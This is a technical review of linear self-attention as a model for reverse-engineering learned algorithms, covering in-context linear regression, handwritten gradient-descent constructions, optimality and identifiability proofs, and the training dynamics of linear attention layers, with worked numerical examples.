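# Linear self-attention as a model for reverse-engineering learned algorithms, and how far its lessons transfer

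## What linear self-attention is and what counts as reverse-engineering it

Linear self-attention is a simplified form of the attention layer, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Transformers are the neural networks behind most large language models. Linear self-attention removes the softmax operation, leaving only matrix multiplication and addition. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small networks of these layers on clean mathematical tasks and then tried to recover, from the trained weights, an explicit algorithm that does the same computation. Reverse-engineering such a network means finding a procedure that a person could have written by hand and that predicts the network's output and, ideally, what its middle layers compute.

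### From softmax attention to linear self-attention

A Transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. A token stands for a word or part of a word in a language model, and is a short list of numbers in the regression experiments. The network represents each token as a vector, and each layer updates all the vectors at once.

In an attention layer, three weight matrices turn every token into three further vectors, called its query, its key and its value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into the token that the layer is updating. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, gives the operation as

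Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum. The resulting weights are positive and add up to one, so each token receives a weighted average of the values. The division by √d_k keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax barely responds to changes in them.

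A full layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) multiply each head's output by one more matrix, the projection, and add the sum of the results to the old token to get the new one. Adding the old token back in is called a residual connection, and it lets a layer correct the tokens it receives without having to rebuild them.

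Now delete the softmax. The raw scores become the weights; they may be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The notation also gets shorter, because the four weight matrices of a head only ever act in two products, key with query and projection with value. Stack the tokens as the columns of a matrix Z, write Q for the merged key and query matrices (no longer the matrix of queries in the formula above) and P for the merged value and projection matrices. With a single head, the layer is

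Z → Z + (1/n) P Z (Zᵀ Q Z)

which is the form that Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, use. The bracket ZᵀQZ is a table with the score of every pair of tokens. Multiplying Z by that table forms the weighted sums, P transforms them, and the factor 1/n, with n the number of examples in the prompt, turns sums into averages. Many papers add one detail. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, insert a mask M, so that the update reads P Z M (ZᵀQZ). M is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, and it keeps the last token, whose answer is still missing, from contributing to anyone's weighted sum.

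### What "linear" means here

The name misleads. Z occurs three times in the update, so every entry of the attention term is a cubic polynomial in the numbers of the prompt: double them all and the term grows eightfold. Linearity holds for one token at a time. Fix the rest of the prompt, apply the mask, and the last token z becomes z + (1/n)(P Z M Zᵀ Q) z, which is a matrix times z. The other tokens determine the matrix and the last token passes through it. (Without the mask, the last token also enters its own weighted sum, and that can add a term cubic in z.)

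Stacking layers raises the degree quickly. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) covers the same layer under another name and without residual connections. In that setting, a stack of L layers is a polynomial in which every term has degree 3^L. Residual connections add terms of lower degree, so the models in question have degree at most 3^L, which is 3 for one layer, 9 for two and 243 for five.

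The smallest possible case shows what such a polynomial looks like. Let the prompt be one token that holds one number z, and let a be the product of the first layer's two weights. The layer outputs z + az³. Send that through a second layer whose weights multiply to b and the result is

z + (a + b)z³ + 3ab z⁵ + 3a²b z⁷ + a³b z⁹

Four of these coefficients depend on the weights, but only two free numbers determine them. With realistic prompts, the expanded polynomial becomes unreadable after a few layers. Its coefficients are still just as tightly dependent, so a short description can exist even when the full expansion is too long to read. In practice, people simplify one layer and then iterate it.

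Linear self-attention is older than the Transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces it to networks that Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, in which a "slow" network learns by gradient descent to write the weights of a second, "fast" network while the input is still arriving. Each write adds the outer product of a value and a key to the fast weight matrix, and reading means multiplying that matrix by a query. This is equivalent to linear attention because matrix multiplication is associative: V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q. The left side is attention over a list of stored tokens, while the right side multiplies the query by a single matrix that sums them up. The matrix has a fixed size however long the input is, which is why some deployed language models use relatives of this layer. Its capacity is also limited, because keys with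 d components allow at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Once the layer has stored more than d key-value pairs, a query retrieves a mixture of values. The right side is more useful for understanding the layer because it shows that the prompt builds a linear map, which is then applied to the query.

### In-context linear regression

The standard task comes from work on in-context learning, the ability of a model to improve at a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Large language models do this with a few French words and their English translations, for example, but it is hard to tell whether they have learned anything from the examples or only recognised a task they met in training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, replaced language with a problem where the difference is measurable. For each prompt they drew a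 random vector w with 20 components and a set of random inputs x, computed y = wᵀx for each input, and gave the model the pairs followed by one more x, whose y it had to predict. The network's weights cannot hold the answer because every prompt has its own w.

The model was an ordinary softmax Transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. With 20 examples in the prompt, just enough to determine w, its normalised squared error was 0.02, where exact least squares reaches zero. With 40 examples, the error fell to 0.0006. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because a predictor that picked the best of the 32 million training vectors w for each new prompt would still have an error of about 0.2.

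Two textbook methods for this problem recur throughout the literature. Least squares finds the w that makes the sum of squared errors on the examples as small as possible, and it can do so in one go with a formula. Gradient descent approaches the same w by steps. It starts from a guess, works out in which direction the error falls fastest, and moves a little way in that direction. For the loss (1/2n) Σ(wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)², one step from the guess w = 0 with step size η gives

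w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and so the prediction (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀx_query)

Each known answer yᵢ is weighted in proportion to the dot product of its input with the new input. This is a weighted sum with raw scores as the weights, which is what linear self-attention computes. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights for a single layer that make it perform exactly this step when each token holds an x and its y, and the last token, the query token, holds the new x and a zero. Such a set of handwritten weights is called a construction. It shows that the layer can run the algorithm, but not whether training would find those weights.

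In parallel work on softmax Transformers, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) compared trained models' predictions with those of nearest neighbours, several versions of gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). On data without noise, the high-capacity models came closest to least squares, with a normalised squared difference in predictions below 0.01. One-layer models best matched a single gradient step, though not closely. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and models with eight or more resembled least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues removed the softmax, their "first (and only) departure from the standard model", which let them compare the trained weights themselves with the construction.

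### Why this setting suits reverse engineering

Linear self-attention is attractive because anyone can substitute a set of weights into its formula, multiply out, and see what the layer does to each block of the prompt. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis that explicitly makes the case for linear attention, Ott (2025) restricts the weights so that each layer acts as a gradient step and all L layers share one free matrix A. For standard Gaussian data, the training loss then simplifies to the expected value of ‖(I − (1/n)AᵀXXᵀ)^L‖², where X holds the example inputs and the double bars denote the sum of squared entries. No comparable formula is available for a softmax network of the same depth.

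There is also less to interpret than the parameter count suggests, because only the products P and Q affect the output. The separate key, query, value and projection matrices can therefore look like noise even when the computation isn't noisy. The same is true of softmax attention. Without the softmax, multiplying P by any nonzero number and dividing Q by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

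A few lines of code can also generate unlimited prompts, so training need never repeat one, and an experimenter can test the model on inputs of any size or shape. For linear attention, an experimenter can even check whether a dataset determines the function that a layer must compute to fit it exactly. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) treats the layer as an ordinary linear model whose inputs are fixed polynomial features of the prompt. If the matrix of average products of those features has full rank, all linear attention layers that fit the data exactly compute the same function, including on prompts outside the dataset.

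Finally, statisticians have studied linear regression for two centuries. They know the best achievable prediction and many ways to reach it, so researchers have a list of candidate algorithms to compare a network with, which they lack for a task like summarising a letter. The risk is that some candidate will always be the closest match, even if the network runs an algorithm that no textbook contains. The one-layer models, for example, resembled a gradient step "best" but still not well.

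### Four standards of match

Claims that a network "implements" an algorithm rest on evidence of widely varying strength. The weakest evidence is a behavioural match, in which the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. Von Oswald and colleagues tested for this on 10,000 fresh regression tasks, comparing both the predictions and their sensitivity to small changes in the new input. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because different algorithms can pass the same test.

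In one-dimensional regression with two examples per prompt, least squares computes w as Σxy divided by Σx², while one gradient step from zero with step size 1 computes Σxy divided by the number of examples. If every example input is either 1 or −1, Σx² and the number of examples are both 2, so the two methods always agree and no number of such prompts can distinguish them. But they disagree if the rule is y = 3x and the inputs are 2 and −2. Σxy is then 24, so least squares divides by 8 and gets the correct w = 3, while the gradient step divides by 2 and gets 12.

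The next standard is therefore a match on unfamiliar inputs. von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on inputs between −1 and 1, then tested it on wider and narrower ranges and, separately, with w rescaled. The layer's error tracked that of one gradient step throughout, including where the gradient step does badly because its step size no longer fits. The shared failures are more informative than the shared successes, because any good method gives nearly the right answer on easy prompts, while different methods tend to fail in different ways.

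Two procedures can give the same output on every input but compute it differently. Given the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new input 4, one procedure adds up the products xy to get 15, adds up the squares of the example inputs to get 5, and answers 15/5 × 4 = 12. Another first divides all three inputs by √5, so that the squares of the example inputs sum to one, then adds up the products of the rescaled example inputs with y and multiplies the total by the rescaled new input. It also answers 12, and the two procedures agree for any other numbers as well. Only their intermediate values distinguish them, since the first keeps the inputs as 1, 2 and 4 while the second rescales them to about 0.45, 0.89 and 1.79.

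A layer-wise match does that by comparing the network's internal state after each layer with the algorithm's state after each step. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear Transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, extracted an update rule from the weights, and ran the rule alongside the network. After each of four layers, the squared difference between their states, divided by the size of the matrix, stayed below 6 × 10⁻⁴. This standard adds little for a one-layer network, which has no intermediate state to compare.

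The strictest standard is a weight match, which requires the trained matrices to equal those of a construction, up to changes that don't affect the function the model computes. Henry and colleagues prove that, outside exceptional cases, if two one-layer, one-head models give the same output at every token for all inputs, their matrices P and Q can differ only by multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it. Deeper stacks allow more such changes, because one layer can transform its output and the next can undo the transformation. This result is for stacks without residual connections. Residual connections carry tokens forward in their old coordinates, so they generally prevent this. After correcting for scale, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights of their one-layer model with those of the construction and found that the averaged network had the same loss.

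Trained weights never match a construction exactly, so researchers have to decide which differences to ignore. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a few large entries dominate the input and output weights of a linear self-attention model, but the remaining entries are not exactly zero. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) simplifies more aggressively, forcing each learned matrix into a block pattern with two free numbers in Transformers trained to classify from examples in the prompt. The outputs of the resulting rule track those of the original network with an R² of about 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers usually justify ignoring such differences by checking that the outputs barely change, so most claimed weight matches depend partly on a behavioural test.

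## Proofs of what the best linear attention layer computes

Researchers check trained weights against a construction small enough to work through by hand. The construction performs gradient descent without storing the weight vector that gradient descent normally updates.

### A gradient step as a change to the targets

An attention layer updates tokens, and in this task the tokens hold data. Gradient descent updates a weight vector w, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues close this gap by moving the change from the weights to the data. Start from weights w₀ and the loss (1/2n) Σ(w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)². One step with step size η changes the weights by

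Δw = −(η/n) Σ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

After the step, the error on example i is (w₀ + Δw)ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ. This equals w₀ᵀxᵢ − (yᵢ − Δwᵀxᵢ), the error the old weights would make if the target were yᵢ − Δwᵀxᵢ. So the layer doesn't need to store w, because it can subtract Δwᵀx from every target and leave the weights unchanged.

One head is enough for this. Each token holds an input x followed by its target y, and the matrices, with a semicolon between rows, are

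W_K = W_Q = [ I  0 ; 0  0 ]

W_V = [ 0  0 ; w₀ᵀ  −1 ]

projection = (η/n) I

The key and query matrices keep x and erase y, so the score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀxⱼ. The value matrix erases x and puts the current error, w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ, where y was. Token j therefore receives (η/n) Σ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀxⱼ in its last entry, which is the desired change, −Δwᵀxⱼ. The query token enters as (x, −w₀ᵀx) and leaves with −(w₀ + Δw)ᵀx in its last entry. Multiplying that entry by −1 gives the updated prediction.

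Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.4, the examples' values are −2 and −4, and the query's scores with them are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is −2 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −30. The projection multiplies this sum by 0.4/2 = 0.2, and adding the result changes the query's last entry from 0 to −6. Flipping the sign gives the layer's prediction, 6. In the same pass, the examples' targets change from 2 and 4 to 0 and 0, because the updated weight fits both examples exactly.

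If the same layer receives the prompt (1, 2), (1, 2), with the same rule and the same new input, both scores are 3, the weighted sum is −12, and the layer outputs 2.4.

A step size of 1 would have solved this prompt exactly, but it gives 15 on the previous prompt. With one input variable, a step from zero gives the true slope times η times the mean of x². The ideal η is therefore 1 divided by the mean of x², which is 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 2, and 1 for the inputs 1 and 1. The weights hold a single η, and the layer can't divide by a number it has computed from the prompt. Training can only find the η with the lowest average error over prompts, and von Oswald and colleagues report that their trained layers reach such a compromise.

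Depth helps. After one layer with η = 0.4, the targets in the prompt (1, 2), (1, 2) are both 1.2, and a further layer with η = 1 removes the rest and brings the prediction to 6. On the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) the added layer does nothing, since the targets are already zero. Two layers with step sizes 0.4 and 1 thus solve both prompts exactly. They still fail on (2, 4), (2, 4), where they answer −4.8. (From the second layer on, the mask that silences the query token becomes essential. The query's last entry is no longer zero, and without the mask it would count as one more example.)

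The construction also depends on the input format, because x and y must be in the same token for the layer to compute their product. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, points out that linear attention always multiplies three copies of its input. The prompt must therefore include an identity matrix as the third factor if the layer is to compute the product of only two blocks. Hagiwara instead proposes adding trainable constant matrices to the keys, queries and values. The layer can then also output a constant, its own input, or a product of two blocks, and Hagiwara uses it to express gradient descent for ridge regression.

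### Why one gradient step is optimal for a single layer

These matrices show that a layer can take a gradient step. Some other setting of the same matrices might still predict better. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that none does, for one kind of data. They draw every input x and every task vector w from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which all directions have the same spread, and add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the answers. The model is one linear attention layer with one head, and the query token doesn't contribute to the sums. Under these conditions, every set of weights that minimises the expected squared error outputs

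η Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀx_query

for one particular positive η, which here includes the factor 1/n. This is a gradient step from w = 0.

The proof starts from the ideal predictor. For Gaussian tasks and noise, this is ridge regression with penalty σ², whose weight vector is ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the example inputs and y is the vector of answers. The attention layer also makes its prediction by applying a weight vector, u, to the new input, and it computes u from the prompt. Because new inputs are equally likely in every direction, the expected loss is a constant plus the expected squared distance between u and ŵ. Minimising the loss therefore means making u as close to ŵ as the layer can. The layer cannot match ŵ exactly, because ŵ contains a matrix inverse and u is built only from sums of the products xxᵀ, xy and y².

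Symmetry then rules out most of what u could contain. Reversing the signs of w and the noise gives an equally likely prompt with the same inputs and every answer negated. Both the ideal ŵ and Σ yᵢxᵢ change sign too. Terms in xxᵀ and y² don't change, so if they move u towards ŵ in one prompt, they move it away by the same amount in the negated prompt. That leaves Σ yᵢxᵢ, perhaps multiplied by some matrix. Since the distribution of the data is unchanged by rotation, the matrix must treat every direction alike, so it is a scalar multiple of the identity. Mahankali and colleagues formalise this by showing that replacing ŵ with η Σ yᵢxᵢ in the loss changes the loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on the layer's weights. A layer can match η Σ yᵢxᵢ exactly, so every minimiser must do so.

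"Optimal" here means the best of a weak class. For data without noise, Ahn and colleagues derive the best step size, which is η = n/(n + d + 1) when averaging over the n examples, where d is the number of input components. With this step size, the error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the variance of y. For 20 components and 20 examples, the best linear attention layer leaves 51% of the variance, compared with 2% for the softmax Transformer of Garg and colleagues. With 40 examples, the linear layer leaves 34%.

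The theorem also holds when the labels don't come from a linear rule. Mahankali and colleagues replace wᵀx with a random function f and assume only that its distribution stays the same when the inputs are rotated or the sign of f is flipped. A random neural network of any depth and width qualifies if its first and last layers have independent Gaussian weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on the *linear* regression loss, possibly with a different η, and the proof hardly changes because it uses only these two symmetries. I read this as a caution about one-layer results. We may learn little about the task from finding a gradient step in a trained layer, because on symmetric data there is nothing else useful for the layer to compute.

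### Unequal scales and preconditioning

Rotation symmetry disappears when some inputs vary more than others. Suppose x has two uncorrelated components with variances 1 and 0.01, and the prompt is long. One plain gradient step from zero with step size η recovers a fraction η of the first weight and 0.01η of the second. Setting η = 1 therefore recovers the first weight but only 1% of the second, while η = 100 recovers the second but makes the first 100 times too large. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. If that matrix is the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix S, it multiplies the first component of the gradient by 1 and the second by 100, so one step with η = 1 recovers both weights.

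Mahankali and colleagues prove that when the inputs have covariance S and the task vectors have covariance S⁻¹, the best layer outputs η Σ yᵢ (S⁻¹xᵢ)ᵀx_query. They change variables to divide out the scales, which reduces the problem to the one they have already solved. The assumption about the task vectors matters because it makes the components of w large where the inputs are small, so that every direction contributes equally to y.

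Ahn and colleagues keep the task vectors standard Gaussian, and get a more cautious preconditioner. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance λ, the best layer multiplies the gradient by

1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λ + (1/n) × total variance )

where the total runs over all directions. With many examples this approaches 1/λ. With few examples, the second term holds it back. In the case above, the inverse covariance would multiply the small component by 100, while the formula gives about 95 for 2,000 examples and only 16 for 20. Caution pays on short prompts because chance correlations with the large component drown out the signal from the small one, and a factor of 100 would mostly amplify the accident.

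In both versions the preconditioner is a fixed matrix stored in the weights and suited to the average prompt in the training distribution. Newton's method, the classical remedy for unequal scales, would invert the covariance of the examples in the current prompt. A single linear attention layer can't do that, so it applies the correction for its training data even to prompts with different scales.

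### What is known for several layers

For deeper stacks the theorems get weaker and rely heavily on restrictions on the weights. Ahn and colleagues first require that each layer write only to the last entry of a token, where the targets are, and that its scores depend only on the inputs, through one free matrix A per layer. In block form, P = [ 0  0 ; 0  1 ] and Q = −[ A  0 ; 0  0 ]. Under this restriction, L layers take exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, whatever the matrices A are. The theorems that follow therefore concern which preconditioners are best. They don't establish whether a deep linear Transformer would implement gradient descent rather than something else without the restriction.

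For two layers, standard Gaussian data and symmetric matrices A, Ahn and colleagues prove that there is a global minimum where both matrices are diagonal. At this minimum, the model performs gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. This is the only global optimum they establish for more than one layer.

For any number of layers, they give the inputs covariance S and the task vectors covariance S⁻¹, and consider the weights for which every A is a multiple of S⁻¹. They prove that the gradient of the training loss gets arbitrarily close to zero within this set, though it may never reach zero. The proof follows a path inside the set along which the loss falls at least as fast as it would if the weights could move in any direction. Because the loss can't drop below zero, it can't keep falling at a steady rate, so the full gradient must become arbitrarily small along the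 path. A point where the gradient is zero is a critical point, where training could stop, but it may be a poorer local minimum or a saddle rather than the global minimum.

A looser restriction lets each layer rewrite the inputs too, through a second matrix B, so that P = [ B  0 ; 0  1 ]. The same kind of result holds, with each A a multiple of S⁻¹ and each B a multiple of the identity. When S is the identity, the resulting algorithm is GD++, von Oswald and co-authors' name for gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step. If the examples have mean square s in some direction, each step multiplies their components in that direction by 1 − γs, for some constant γ, so the mean square becomes s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.5, mean squares of 1 and 0.1 become 0.25 and about 0.09. Their ratio, the condition number, falls from 10 to less than 3, so a single step size suits both directions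 much better. Unlike a fixed preconditioner, this correction depends on the examples in the prompt.

Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points, and they leave open whether the others correspond to gradient methods. In their experiments, three-layer models settled at weights of the predicted form with a loss near zero, but the proof does not establish this.

### When the data determine the function

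A theorem about the minimiser is most useful for interpreting a trained model when no other function fits the data equally well. For standard Gaussian regression, Mahankali and colleagues show that all minimisers give the same predictions. For other datasets, the full-rank test from *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* can show that all exact fits compute the same function.

Multiply out the layer, and each entry of its output at the last token is a weighted sum of products of the form

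⟨zⱼ, zₖ⟩ × (entry ℓ of the last token)

where zⱼ is the list of the j-th entries of all the tokens. These products are the features in the test, and the layer's weights only enter through the coefficients. For tokens (x, y) with a single input variable there are six of them: Σx², Σxy and Σy², each multiplied by the query's x or by the query's last entry. The gradient step puts all its weight on Σxy × x_query.

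As in any linear regression, the coefficients are unique if no feature is a weighted sum of the others across the dataset. Suppose every training prompt followed the rule y = 2x. Then Σxy would always equal 2Σx², and a layer that computed 2Σx² without using the y values would fit as well as one that took a gradient step. The two layers would give different answers on a prompt with y = 3x. Full rank rules out such overlaps, and it can be checked by testing whether the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products is positive.

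Prompts whose entries are independent random numbers pass the test under two mild conditions. The distribution must have a positive second moment, and its fourth moment must be larger than the square of the second. The last condition excludes entries that are always plus or minus the same number, such as the inputs of 1 and −1 in the earlier example.

The standard regression format fails the test because the query's last entry is always zero. This makes three of the six features zero on every prompt, so their coefficients can take any value without affecting the output, as long as every query has that zero. Even a perfectly trained layer can therefore differ from the construction in the weights that multiply that entry, and anyone comparing the two has to leave those weights out.

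The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that fails it may still determine the function. It also requires that some layer with the chosen number of heads fit the data exactly, unless that number is at least the square of the token length. One-layer regression doesn't meet this requirement, since even the best layer leaves an error, so the direct proof for Gaussian data is still useful. For layers that fit only approximately, the bound on their disagreement grows as the eigenvalue shrinks, and with the sixth power of the size of the prompt, so a tiny positive eigenvalue guarantees little agreement on large inputs.

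*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* trains models on a lookup task in which each prompt contains four key-value pairs and a query that equals one of the keys. With Gaussian keys and values, the smallest eigenvalue was 0.06, and models with one, two, four and eight heads all learned the function that generated the data. With orthonormal keys and values, the smallest eigenvalue was zero, and the trained models computed different functions, although they could represent a correct solution.

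Even when the function is unique, different weights can compute it. For example, splitting a head into two copies, each with half of P, leaves the output unchanged. A less obvious example is regression with one input variable. The gradient step uses x as the key and y as the value, and adds up (xᵢ × x_query) × yᵢ. A layer with the roles exchanged adds up (yᵢ × x_query) × xᵢ. The sums are identical for every prompt, so testing the outputs can't distinguish the two layers. This is one of the exceptions to the uniqueness theorem of Henry and colleagues. The ambiguity disappears with two or more input variables and a single head.

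The same rewriting also reduces finding the best layer to a problem with a known solution. One fits the coefficients by least squares, then splits the resulting matrix into heads with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. However, the solution may need as many heads as the square of the token length.

### Other algorithms in the same kind of layer

In the lookup task, the ideal layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, and sums the results. This is the formula for a gradient step from zero, with keys as inputs and values as targets. Statisticians would call it kernel smoothing, a weighted sum of known answers in which more similar inputs count for more. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence, but consider the smoothing view too narrow because it covers only one layer and doesn't explain how several layers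 keep reducing the same loss. Their objection seems right for deep models, but for a single layer, "gradient descent", "lookup" and "smoothing" are names for the same computation, so no experiment on the layer could favour one of them.

Linear attention can also implement algorithms very different from gradient descent. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* shows that one linear attention layer with enough heads, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any Turing machine up to a chosen size and number of steps. This doesn't show that a trained layer simulates a Turing machine, and a construction of gradient descent likewise doesn't show that a trained layer runs gradient descent.

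A closer rival appears in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*. For one input variable and a line that needn't pass through the origin, least squares has an exact formula:

prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(x_query − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the examples, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the answers. The formula adapts to the scale of each prompt. Given (2, 4), (4, 8) and the new input 3, it yields 6, while the gradient step with η = 0.4 yields 24. The obstacle is the division by V. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so the construction borrows the division from layer normalisation, a standard Transformer component that subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides them by their standard deviation.

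The network has two layers with two heads each, and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the means from x and y. In the second layer, one head writes a very small number c, proportional to C(x − x̄), into one entry and −c into another. The other head writes V and −V into the remaining two. The token's attention output is (V, c, −c, −V), which has mean zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly V/√2, because c is too small to affect it much. Layer normalisation divides all four entries by this standard deviation, which turns c into √2c/V. If V is 4 and c is 0.01, the result is about 0.0035. The output weights scale it back up. The construction is approximate because it relies on c being tiny. It also needs a long prompt, because the query token isn't masked and slightly distorts the means.

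The network needs normalisation as well as linear attention, because without normalisation it would compute a polynomial and could not divide. Its attention layers are standard. For the same prompt format, the paper also writes out weights for a three-layer network without normalisation that takes two gradient steps.

The paper then checks whether training finds the closed form. It trains ten networks on prompts with 50 examples each, using the least-squares prediction as the target. If a network divides by V as the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should rise and fall with 1/V across prompts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two runs. In one of those two, the entry that the construction uses for its answer also tracked the least-squares prediction closely, apart from its sign. But the run with the lowest test error had a correlation of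 only 0.51, and another run that predicted almost as well had 0.10. Those networks must have reached nearly the same predictions in some other way, which the paper does not identify.

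## Theory of how training finds the algorithm

A proof that some weights are optimal doesn't show whether training reaches them from a random start. For a single linear attention layer, theorists can describe the whole course of training with equations.

### Convergence to the best layer

Even one layer has a non-convex loss, because the layer multiplies its weights together. With one input variable, let v be the value weight and u the merged key-query weight. The prediction depends on these weights only through their product uv. If the best product is 1, then u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 are both optimal, but their midpoint, u = v = 0, is not. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, since the slope in each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a network that started exactly there would never learn.

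Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that a linear self-attention layer trained from suitable starting weights converges to a global minimum. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, which may have unequal scales, and standard Gaussian task vectors. At the minimum, the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent with the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues derived.

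The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Along the training path, the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum), for some fixed μ > 0. The gradient therefore can't vanish before the loss reaches its minimum, and the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

The inequality fails when all the weights are zero, so the theorem requires a starting point from which training stays away from that case. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start with zeros for the weights that the optimal layer doesn't use, and show that these weights stay at zero. They give the value weight and the key-query matrix the same size σ, which must lie below a bound, and choose a key-query matrix with no negative eigenvalues. When σ is small, μ shrinks in proportion to σ², so the theorem guarantees only slow progress from very small initial weights. Ordinary training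 doesn't begin with so many weights at exactly zero, and the paper leaves open what happens from other starting points.

The layer's step size depends on the length of the training prompts and stays fixed after training. If training prompts have N examples and test prompts have M, the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order 1/M + 1/N². Longer test prompts shrink only the first term. For instance, with 20 standard Gaussian inputs and 40 examples per training prompt, the layer learns a step size of 40/61, which suits prompts of that length. On average, it then predicts only about 66% of the right answer, even when the test prompt has a million examples.

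### Changes in the data that the trained layer tolerates

The formula for the trained layer also shows how it behaves when test prompts differ from training prompts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett find that the layer still works for task vectors of any length or direction and when the answers are noisy. If the rule is nonlinear, the layer approaches the best linear fit as the training and test prompts get longer. It also works when the new input comes from a different distribution than the examples, provided the prompt is long.

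The layer fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes, because its preconditioner is fixed. If every input in the prompt is c times as large as in training, the layer's answer is c² times the correct one. Least squares still gives the correct answer after this rescaling, so Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conclude that the layer runs a different algorithm.

Varying the training data does not fix this problem. They draw a new variance for each input variable in each prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and prove that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum. With long prompts, the layer's answer in a direction with variance λ is then λ/3 times the correct one. It is right only when λ is 3, and on average it is a third of what it should be. Since training reaches a global minimum, the error comes from the limits of what one linear layer can express.

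Larger nonlinear models are more robust to changes in the input variances than the linear layer is. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained softmax Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on regression with 20 input variables. A model trained with all variances equal to 1 handled prompts with random variances, but failed when those variances were multiplied by 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped, though at a factor of 9 the model still did worse than least squares. GPT-2 differs from the linear layer in its depth, softmax, normalisation and feedforward layers, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences makes it more robust.

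The GPT-2 models also had a failure of their own, a spike in error on prompts longer than any in training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect the cause is the position encodings, which are trained separately for each position and so remain random for positions not seen in training.

### One drop in the loss or several

Most theoretical work merges the key and query matrices for simplicity. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that merging them changes how the layer learns.

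A head with merged key and query weights adds vβᵀUx_query to the prediction, where β is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt, v is the head's value weight, and U is its key-query matrix. In the simplest version with separate weights, a head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and adds v(βᵀk)(qᵀx_query). Both versions can compute the same functions if there are at least as many heads as input variables.

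When the merged version starts from small weights, its loss stays flat for a while and then drops sharply once. Near zero, v grows at a rate proportional to U, and U at a rate proportional to v, so both grow exponentially, but the loss hardly moves until they reach a noticeable size. Because v multiplies the whole of U, every direction of U receives a sizeable gradient at the same time once v has grown. Training can stop only at zero, which is unstable, or at a global minimum.

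When the key and query weights are separate, the loss falls in steps, with plateaus between them. A head with one key vector and one query vector can learn only one direction, so each further direction needs another head, whose weights are still close to zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated four input variables with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along their principal directions, and 31 examples per prompt. Their formula predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14, and the simulated curves match it. For D input variables, training could pause at 2^D functions, or 16 here. Starting from small weights, the model passes through only D + 1 of them, learning the directions in order of decreasing variance.

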